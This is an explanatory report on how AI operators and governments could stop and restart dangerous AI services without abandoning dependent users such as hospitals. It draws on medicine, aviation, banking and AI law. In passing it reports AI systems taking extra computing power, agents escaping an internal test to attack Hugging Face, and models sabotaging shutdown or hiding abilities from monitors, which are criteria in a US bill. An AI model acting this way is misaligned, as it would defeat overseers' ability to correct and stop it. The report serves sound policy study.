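The argument that others will offer the same capability anyway is a weak reason to keep running a new model that is months ahead of its rivals, because shutting it down removes something attackers cannot easily replace. The argument is much stronger for an old model with several equivalents. A company that uses it should therefore be able to name the substitutes and say how dangerous they are.

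### Halting together

Scientists have stopped dangerous work together before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. An AI shutdown would be harder because, unlike the research pause, it would take a service away from millions of people.

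AI companies could start with an agreement among themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to work out how companies should respond when one of them finds that a released model is dangerous. In their scenario of the model that takes extra computing power, companies would keep existing models off the internet if training them used more than 70% as much computing as training the dangerous one, until researchers have designed a test for such behaviour. Companies would release no new models above that limit, and all of them would help pay for the test. Existing models could keep working without the internet, so many dependent users would lose only part of their service.

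National laws can bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. But the country with the most favourable view of a capability is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse also applies between countries. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore examine what governments would need for a worldwide halt. They focus on the specialised chips that run AI models, because governments can count and inspect chips more easily than they can find copies of software.

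They judge that governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and restrict what happens there, for instance with switches that disable the chips. They give low readiness ratings to tools that monitor or limit computing work through software or the chips themselves, and to controls on ordinary consumers' computers. If governments had to act soon, they might find it easier to turn off a whole data centre than to stop one dangerous use while leaving a hospital's work running.

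Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, and two of them show how differently dependent users could fare:

- **Last-minute Wake-up.** Governments act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. They first respond to the emergency and then monitor computing worldwide, either by switching chips off completely or by permitting work that they can verify. Dependent users would keep their services only if that verification worked.
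- **Chip Production Moratorium.** Governments stop the production of new advanced chips, which rival countries can check fairly easily because the factories are few, large and expensive. Existing services could continue, but so could a dangerous model that was already running.

The other three plans combine measures such as licences, limits on the computing used for training, and threats by governments to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. They mainly aim to prevent future systems, so they would not help much with one that people already use. Most of the five plans depend on some tool that is still far from ready. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected the amount of AI computing to grow tenfold within two years, so it would become harder to track the longer governments waited.

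A coordinated halt also takes away the substitutes that protect dependent users. When one company shuts down a model, both attackers and hospitals may be able to switch to a rival's. If every company stops, neither can. Governments and companies can lessen this conflict between stopping attackers and protecting dependent users by halting only the dangerous capability, or by agreeing beforehand which older and weaker models will stay online.

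## How can a service be stopped and restarted without abandoning its users?

An operator can stop a dangerous model and still look after its users if something safer takes over its work in the meantime. This arrangement, sometimes called *safe fallback*, resembles the backup power supply that hospitals have to keep, except that an operator would start it on purpose rather than in response to an accident. It is also harder to identify a replacement for an AI model than for mains power, because the right replacement depends on the task. An older model may be good enough to summarise insurance files, but only a trained nurse can decide which patient needs a doctor first.

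### What has to be ready beforehand

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to a dangerous model into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation helps dependent users most. Before anything goes wrong, the operator and its safety-critical customers agree on a fallback and write it into their contract. The contract also gives the operator the right to restrict or stop the model, and exempts emergencies from any guarantee of continuous service. Otherwise, penalties for each lost hour would push the operator to restart too soon. Before releasing the model, the operator should also work out what refunds would cost, so that the bill does not influence its decision later.

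The operator then needs a list of who to help first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest separating individual subscribers, commercial customers and safety-critical users, such as companies that build mental health or cybersecurity software. These groups are a useful start, but a hospital may use the same model to treat emergency patients and to plan the canteen menu. It makes more sense to rank uses rather than customers, based on how soon a stop would hurt someone, how badly, whether the loss would be permanent and what else could do the job.

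Much of this information has to come from customers, because an operator often cannot see who uses its model through another company's software. But customers have a reason to exaggerate, since a place on the list means better treatment in an emergency. An operator could discourage this by requiring every customer on the list to maintain a fallback and prove that it works.

Finally, the operator sets its *triggers*, the conditions that start a restriction or shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In that case, safety-critical customers would keep the model, and everyone else would go back to the previous one until the operator had repaired the fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown. Frequent false alarms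 would disrupt users and teach staff to ignore warnings.

### A hospital network loses its model

Suppose that a network of six hospitals uses one model for four jobs. The most urgent is drafting triage notes, which record why a patient has come to the emergency department and how quickly they need care. The network has ranked the jobs and chosen a fallback for each:

| Use | First harm if the model stops | Fallback |
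|---|---|---|
| Triage notes | Within an hour, queues grow and a tired nurse may miss a warning sign | Nurses fill in a short paper form, with an extra nurse on each shift |
| Discharge letters | Within a day, patients go home late and beds stay full | An older model drafts the letters and a doctor checks them |
| Summaries for outpatient clinics | Within a week, appointments run late | Doctors read the files and see fewer patients |
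| Billing codes | Within a month, payments arrive late | The work waits |

One morning, the operator learns that attackers have found a reliable way to make the model break into computer systems. A prepared shutdown might then go as follows:

1. At 9:00 the operator telephones its safety-critical customers, including the network's duty manager. Everyone else gets an email.
2. At 9:15 it narrows access. Most customers' requests now go to an older model. The hospitals keep the current one for triage notes and discharge letters, but only from their own computers and without access to the web.
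3. At 9:30 the hospitals begin to move. Discharge letters go to the older model immediately, because the network has already tested it for them. Emergency departments switch to paper one at a time, starting with the one that practised most recently. If queues become too long, ambulances take new patients elsewhere.
4. At 13:00 the last department reports that it can cope, and the operator stops the model. It would have done so at 15:00 even without that report. It checks that cloud companies have stopped their copies too, and it preserves the weights, the records of use and the hospitals' settings.
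5. That afternoon the operator tells all customers what has stopped, what still works and when they will next hear from it. It leaves out details that would help attackers.
6. Over the next two weeks the operator repairs the model, and outside testers try to defeat the repair. The network runs the repaired model on several hundred old cases, because a change that blocks attackers may also change the notes.
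7. The model returns in stages. At first it drafts notes that nobody relies on, while nurses continue to write their own and the hospital compares the two. Then one department uses it, and later all six. The extra nurses stay until the end.

The hospitals' exemption needs a deadline because it leaves a dangerous model running for four more hours. Granting the exemption at all would be a mistake if attackers could get into the hospitals' accounts or if the model itself were malfunctioning. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a model that hijacks other customers' connections, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, but about 15% of the answers those users get still have nothing to do with their questions. A nurse would notice if a triage note were about antiviral chemistry but might miss an allergy left out of it.

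The automatic limit in that scenario also reacts slowly. It takes effect when customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could mark them. In the first hour, 15% of answers are bad, so people could mark at most 1.5%. Marks could reach 3% only once 30% of answers were bad, about two hours after the trouble started. An operator that relies on complaints should therefore base its limit on how many faults people would see.

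The order for restoring access should depend on the danger. If the problem is misuse by strangers, hospitals can regain access first, because the operator knows who they are. The US government used this order when it restored Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations before the public regained Fable 5. If the model has been giving wrong answers, hospitals should wait until customers who can tolerate mistakes have tried the repaired version.

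A service that runs in several countries may need approval from several regulators to restart. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of AstraZeneca, which paused a Covid-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill and needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK to continue. They also want an extremely high bar for restarting any model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe. If the operator cannot repair such a model, the fallback becomes permanent. The network should therefore ask how long each fallback could last, since staff may be able to manage with paper forms and overtime for two weeks but not for a year.

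### Where the plan could fail

An older model from the same company may share the flaw that led to the shutdown, so the safest fallback is one that works differently, such as a person or a simple program with fixed rules. A model from another developer is less likely to share a flaw that came from training, but attackers may be able to misuse it in the same way.

Other suppliers may also lack room for everyone. Suppose the stopped service handled 40% of all AI use, and the remaining suppliers can each take on 20% more work. Together they could absorb 12 percentage points of the missing 40, or 30% of it. If they divided this capacity equally among all the new requests, they would refuse 70% of a hospital's requests. But if critical services made up only a twentieth of the displaced work, they would all fit, using just 2 of the 12 points. Critical services need contracts that reserve this capacity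 for them, because a supplier that is suddenly full has no other reason to put a hospital ahead of a marketing company. The operator can also help by running an older model on the chips freed by the shutdown.

Nurses who rely on a model to write triage notes may have forgotten how to write a good one unaided, and recent recruits may never have learned. Regular practice would prevent this. A department that has three shifts a day and works one shift a month on paper gives up the model's help only about 1% of the time.

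Practice also shows whether the fallback works. The alternative supplier's product may run on the same model under another name, or the paper forms may require information that the hospital now keeps only in the assistant. Some applications in Kim's study failed silently, so a network that has never switched over cannot assume that its software will either switch correctly or report an error. A test should use real requests at a quiet time, with the main model ready to take over again.

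For a few jobs, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the beginning in decisions such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary work if a mistake during the changeover could kill someone and nobody can safely rehearse the changeover.

### Two medicines that came back

Regulators have more experience withdrawing medicines that some patients badly need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Within weeks, its manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported that patients in trials of the drug had developed PML, a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. The company withdrew Tysabri in February 2005, after three cases.

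Doctors re-examined patients from the trials and found no more cases. An advisory committee then voted unanimously to bring Tysabri back, according to *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by FDA officials Jones and Katz. The FDA agreed on 5 June 2006, although nobody had made the drug safer. The FDA acknowledged in *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* that no one could predict who would get PML and that there was no known treatment. An official accepted that more patients would die, FDAnews (2006) reported.

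The restart conditions limited who could take that risk. The FDA meant the drug mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed, and both patients and doctors had to register. Before each infusion, a nurse went through a checklist. If any answer suggested a problem, the patient needed specific permission from the prescribing doctor to have the infusion. If the clinic did not return the checklist, the company generally sent no more of the drug for that patient. Doctors also had to examine patients three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.

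Many more people developed PML. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* counts 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016) estimates that the infection kills about 20% of the multiple sclerosis patients who get it and seriously disables 40% of the survivors. At those rates, about 110 of the 566 people would die and about 180 would be seriously disabled.

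But the monitoring gradually showed which patients were most at risk. The risk rises with longer treatment, previous use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to the virus that causes PML. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2025) puts the risk at about 1 in 10,000 for patients without these antibodies, and at 1 in 113 for those with high levels after two to four years of treatment. Doctors can now avoid giving Tysabri to the patients at highest risk, which they couldn't do in 2006.

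It is less clear how many cases this has prevented. Krämer, Tenberge and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation* that new cases were not becoming rarer despite the screening. A later review, *Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, credits screening with a significant reduction. The overall rate fell from 3.96 cases per 1,000 patients in 2015 to 3.43 in February 2024. Since these figures include everyone who has ever taken the drug, they could hide a much larger improvement among recent patients. Jones and Katz, who helped to oversee the programme, asked at the end of their summary of it whether it really helps.

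Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, came back because patients asked for it. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it that November. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* lists at least 49 cases of bowel damage from poor blood flow and 21 of serious constipation, some of them fatal. Many patients then wrote to the FDA. Woodcock (2000) replied in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the agency had offered to let severely affected patients keep taking the drug under close supervision, but the company had preferred to withdraw it.

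The FDA and the company took until June 2002 to agree on such a programme. The agency had never before let a product return after a safety withdrawal, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002). The drug was restricted to women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had not helped. Doctors had to declare that they could recognise the complications, and patients had to sign a form saying they understood them. FDA's *Lotronex Tablets (alosetron hydrochloride)* estimated that about 1 woman in 350 would suffer the bowel damage within six months of treatment.

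Even then, patients had to wait about six months for the company to make new supplies. The withdrawal had also ended ongoing clinical trials, although their incomplete data later helped the FDA judge the risk. If the company had accepted restricted use in 2000, the patients who most needed Lotronex might never have lost it.

The FDA relaxed the restrictions in 2016 and, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, ended them in 2023. Reports of complications had been stable since 2002, and use of the drug was falling. The outcome was good, but the falling use makes it hard to know how the programme would have worked for a popular medicine.

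The letters about Lotronex were better evidence than most of the posts about GPT-4o because patients wrote that no other treatment had worked for them, a claim doctors could check. The FDA used this to decide who should get the drug back. An operator that receives thousands of protests could similarly ask each user what they have tried instead.

Restricted access works less well for AI. A Tysabri patient's informed consent counts for a lot because the risk is to her own brain, whereas a company that wants to keep a model with dangerous cyber abilities is accepting a risk to other people. Each medicine also had only one or two approved uses and required a doctor's prescription, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and most people can try a new one without anyone's permission. PML usually took months or years of treatment to appear, which gave doctors time for regular checks. An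 attacker with a capable model may need only hours and, unlike a virus, can study the checks and look for a way around them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had to be repaired before it could return to service. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total (PBS, 2020). MCAS, software Boeing had added to keep the aircraft stable in certain conditions, contributed to both crashes.

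After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency safety directive but let the MAX keep flying (FAA, 2022). The directive did not prevent the second crash, which killed all 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, on 13 March 2019. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted by then (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

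When the MAX was grounded, airlines could fall back on their other aircraft. Fortune (2019) reported that the grounding affected only 40 of United's 4,800 daily flights, and SupplyChainBrain put the MAX's share of Southwest's flights at about 4%. Even so, The Points Guy reports that Southwest cancelled about 20,000 flights and American about 7,800 in the second quarter of 2019, largely because of the grounding. Both airlines postponed the retirement of older jets to fill the gap. An AI operator that wants the same option has to keep its old models ready to run.

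The FAA took 20 months to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes how investigators identified seven safety issues and Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once. The FAA audited the code, tested what happened when parts failed, and watched crews from four airlines handle the aircraft. Pilots from several countries tried out the new training. Experts who had played no part in the original approval reviewed the changes, and nine foreign aviation authorities helped examine how that approval was made. The head of the FAA flew the MAX for two hours.

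HSToday reports that the FAA also judged for itself whether the design changes met the rules, work it might normally have delegated to Boeing. When the FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, airlines still had to modify each existing MAX and train their pilots before it could carry passengers. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that they had to test a sensor system on each aircraft and take it on a trial flight.

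In January 2024, a side panel failed on an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The FAA sent dozens of inspectors to the factories, according to American Machinist. The problem came from how workers had built the aircraft and had nothing to do with MCAS. The long review had examined the fault that caused the crashes, so it was weak evidence about the rest of the company's work. Similarly, an AI operator's fix for one way around its safeguards is weak evidence that there are no others.

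An AI model is also harder to repair convincingly. Engineers could trace the crashes to a particular piece of software, change it and test how the new version handled a sensor failure. The cause of a model's behaviour may be spread across billions of weights, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair can create new problems. Testers can partly compensate by running far more trials than any aircraft could fly. To be 95% confident that a fault affects fewer than one request in a million, they need about three million randomly chosen requests without a failure.

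But attackers choose their requests deliberately and can keep trying. Anthropic says the new safeguard on Fable 5 blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found. If the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A restart condition for an AI model should therefore specify how many attempts an attacker can make before the operator notices and closes the account.

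Twenty months would also be too slow for most AI models. Long before such a review ended, open-weight models would probably have caught up and the developer would have replaced the model. Whoever approves a restart will have to decide within weeks, on weaker evidence than the FAA had, so it is more important to restart in stages and to be able to stop again quickly. Reviewers may also need to examine each use separately, since a model that is safe for drafting discharge letters may still be unsafe when it can run programs on its own. Listing what the tests must cover is much easier for an aircraft, which carries people and freight from one airport to another.

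### Closing a bank that others rely on

Banks are a closer comparison in one respect, because closing a large one can harm companies and people around the world within days. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and other countries made their largest banks write *resolution plans*, often called living wills. A plan sets out how the authorities could close the bank without a government bailout and without interrupting services that others need.

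The bank first lists its critical operations, such as handling payments or holding securities for other firms. For each one, it records the staff, computers and contracts the operation needs, and how it could continue under a new owner or in a *bridge bank*, a temporary bank that the authorities run until they find a buyer. The largest banks must also issue enough debt for investors to absorb the losses. An AI operator could similarly list critical uses and the cloud companies, software and older models each would need.

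The first plans were often poor. In April 2016 the two responsible US regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest and most interconnected American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and required the banks to improve them. The regulators found the weaknesses by reviewing the plans, before anyone needed to use them. If a hospital or an AI operator writes a fallback plan only for its own files, no outsider checks it for such weaknesses.

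When a small American bank fails, regulators usually take it over on a Friday, and by Monday customers can use their accounts at the bank that has bought it. Larger failures in March 2023 were less orderly. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and many technology companies needed that money to pay their staff. Over the weekend, the government made an exception and guaranteed all the deposits.

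Nine days after that closure, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse with state support. They had a resolution plan but considered a takeover less dangerous for the financial system. In both cases customers kept their money, but governments departed from the normal rules or from their own plans. Shutting down an AI system that many people depend on is likely to create the same pressure to improvise, especially if the plan protects some users and leaves out others who turn out to matter.

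Bank resolution plans are a poor guide to shutting down a dangerous model because they aim to keep a failed bank's services running under a new owner. A dangerous model's service has to stop, whoever owns it. The plans would be a much better guide for an AI company that goes bankrupt while its system is still safe, since another operator could take over the weights, the machines and the customers.

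Regulators can also tell whether a troubled bank has recovered by measuring its capital and cash, though they sometimes misjudge both, and there is no equivalent measure for a model. They can look for a buyer over a weekend, while branches and markets are closed. An AI service has no such break, because users such as emergency departments need their triage notes on weekends as well.

AI operators can test a shutdown plan on a small scale, an advantage over bank regulators, who cannot briefly close a large bank to test theirs. For example, an operator can move one hospital to its fallback for an hour on a quiet night, find out what breaks, and switch it back.

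## What powers do governments have to stop a system in use?

If an operator refuses to shut down an AI system, someone else needs the legal power to force it to. Few AI laws give anyone that power. Perez's survey lists seven laws or sets of rules with binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts and two sets of Chinese rules. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean acts provide for halting a system in operation. The others mainly restrict a service or a customer's right to use it.

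The survey leaves out laws about particular activities, such as driving, so its count understates governments' powers. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft regardless of the software it runs. Such laws are less likely to cover a general-purpose AI model, because no single regulator oversees everything people do with it.

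### Four questions and four kinds of stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. A switch is of little use until the law also settles who may use it and when. The article therefore asks four questions about any power to stop:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may order the stop, and who may object?
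- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence?

These powers depend on the technology, and Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption. The simplest is the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press when they see someone in trouble, but people don't always press it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then campaigned for people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

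A chemical plant needs a *sequenced* stop, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. A railway needs a *networked* stop, because halting one train affects the trains behind it. A passenger alarm pulled between stations therefore alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. AI agents need a *distributed* stop, Perez's last kind. The developer, the cloud company and the customer can each stop only part of such a system, and the system itself may work against them.

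An AI service that hospitals rely on is also like the chemical plant, because stopping it carelessly can hurt people. Perez gives an example from Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above the town, and its engineer had not applied enough hand brakes to hold it. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed. That engine had been supplying the air brakes, and as the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The firefighters had the authority and a good reason to stop the engine, but they did not know that the air brakes depended on it.

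### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the power to stop a running system belongs to private companies and organisations, while public authorities have the power to stop a system from being made available on the market. The Act barely connects these two sets of powers.

| Provision | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The provider of a high-risk system | Build in a way for a human overseer to stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
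| Article 20 | The provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | The same dates |
| Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Suspend its use if it may be dangerous, and report this | The same dates |
| Articles 79 to 82 | National authorities, with the Commission settling disputes | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission | Tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

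The later dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the December 2027 date covers stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The August 2028 date covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". It does not specify who may order the overseer to press the button, or on what evidence, and no public authority can press it. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must suspend its use as soon as it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, which is a fairly low bar. A hospital would then have to switch off a system that its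 patients need, and the Act does not specify what it should use instead.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority examines a system it suspects is dangerous. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the company up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. If the company does nothing, the authority must restrict or ban the system. Article 80 covers systems that a company has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and Article 82 lets the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. If another country objects to a national ban, the European Commission decides under Article 81 whether the ban was justified.

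Authorities will have little use for these powers before December 2027, because the rules for high-risk systems, including the definition of "high-risk", do not apply until then. They can already act against practices that the Act bans outright. Even after December 2027, the Act will mostly exempt high-risk systems that were in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly. Authorities may therefore find it hardest to use these powers against the systems people have relied on longest.

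Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. The Commission may request a model's withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", and the article sets no specific standard of evidence for doing so. If the provider refuses, the Commission cannot switch the model off, but it can impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so the same model could remain available elsewhere.

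Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models promise to restrict or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

| Law | Who may stop what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
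| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force since January 2026) | The science minister may order a company to cease or correct a violation | After finding that it has broken its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force since March 2026) | Companies must repair, suspend or recall a system, and state agencies may require suspension, recall or reassessment | After a serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Regulators may order a company to suspend its service | If it refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
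| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The company must limit or stop the service; regulators may suspend it, and may order the company to stop it if it refuses to make corrections | The company's duty begins when it discovers a major security threat |

Korea's emergency shutdown is the most direct of these powers. An agency can require a company to activate a shutdown, but the minister can only recommend that companies build the means to do so. A company may also refuse if it has "good cause". Perez doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no office dedicated to using it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI act mentions the shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

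China's 2026 rules do the most to prepare users for the end of a service. Companies must set security requirements in advance for closing a service, notify users before it ends, and store their records if they stop it because of a security threat. The rules cover AI companions and similar products, so they would help someone losing a companion more than a hospital losing its record system.

Under Vietnam's law, systems that were already running have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. The state can still ask for a suspension during this period if a system could cause serious harm. None of these laws fully sets out when a stopped system may run again. A company challenging an order would have to rely mainly on the country's general administrative law.

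Many other countries have no comparable power. Perez found that Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom, among others, had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Japan has an AI law, but it gives the government no power to halt a system.

### The United States

No US law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement with developers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can let the government examine these for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises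 mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5.

State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. The only state law among Perez's seven is California's AI Transparency Act, which is about labelling AI-made images, video and audio. If a company licenses its system to a customer who removes the ability to add such labels, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Perez found no binding duty to stop a whole system in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or thirteen state laws on companion chatbots. State attorneys general can still ask a court to forbid an unlawful practice, but the survey does not count this general remedy.

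California nearly went further in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves, which a company that publishes its weights cannot shut down. Cloud companies would have needed to be able to shut down the machines on which customers trained or ran such models.

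SB 1047 would also have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer's safety plan would have had to describe the conditions under which it would shut a model down, so outsiders could have judged those conditions in advance. But the bill set no limit on how much disruption was acceptable and did not require a fallback. It also gave no state official an emergency power to order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have sought a court order.

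Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. A law about dependent users would have to take use into account, since a cheap model that schedules ambulances may be harder to stop than an expensive one that writes advertisements. SB 53, which California passed the following year, contains no shutdown duty.

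### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create the shutdown power that US law lacks. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. These companies could include cloud companies that host another developer's model, as well as developers themselves.

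These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
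- Behaviour that neither the developer nor the operator intended and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- A system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill itself lets the Secretary act only after an incident, so a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, like the flaw in Fable 5, would probably not be enough.

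The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in support of the bill. But that attack began in an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped.

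After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The bill makes no exception to the preservation requirement for a model whose stored copy is itself dangerous. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not pause the order, so a hospital might go without the system for a week before the Secretary's review ended. The bill gives hospitals and other users no part in this process. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting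 the system.

Some older US laws limit how long an emergency order can last. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop without going to court if a lawsuit would take too long, but the order generally lasts no more than sixty days. Adding a similar limit to the Kill Switch bill would force officials to justify a suspension again before extending it.

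The U.S. House of Representatives records the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also tested whether the lack of stopping powers matters in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and analysed the other 1,400, then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

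Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately under the same rules. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure and personally decided the disputed cases that involved AI agents or physical harm.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems 76 times, government agencies intervened 58 times and courts 41 times, and a platform or cloud company cut off access 34 times. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it only 32 times.

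Perez then examined what had been missing in the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make someone else do so. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after journalists had documented racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126 incidents, the technical means did not exist.

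Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing part was legal authority in about 90% of cases of economic or societal harm, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm and 14% of cases involving AI agents. New legal powers would therefore help least with AI agents, the systems that act most independently, unless companies also had to build ways to stop them.

The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop, because the harm was already over. Yet Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests, which came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Both decisions interrupted a continuing programme, so that doesn't explain the different treatment. If more withdrawals after an accident counted as stops, the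 share of cases without a stop would fall.

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Even where the models agreed, their answers were not always right. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases of this kind and changed five. There is no measure of agreement on whether the missing part was legal or technical, and one coding rule makes the legal answer more likely. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although the rules also say that companies cannot reliably screen for it in advance.

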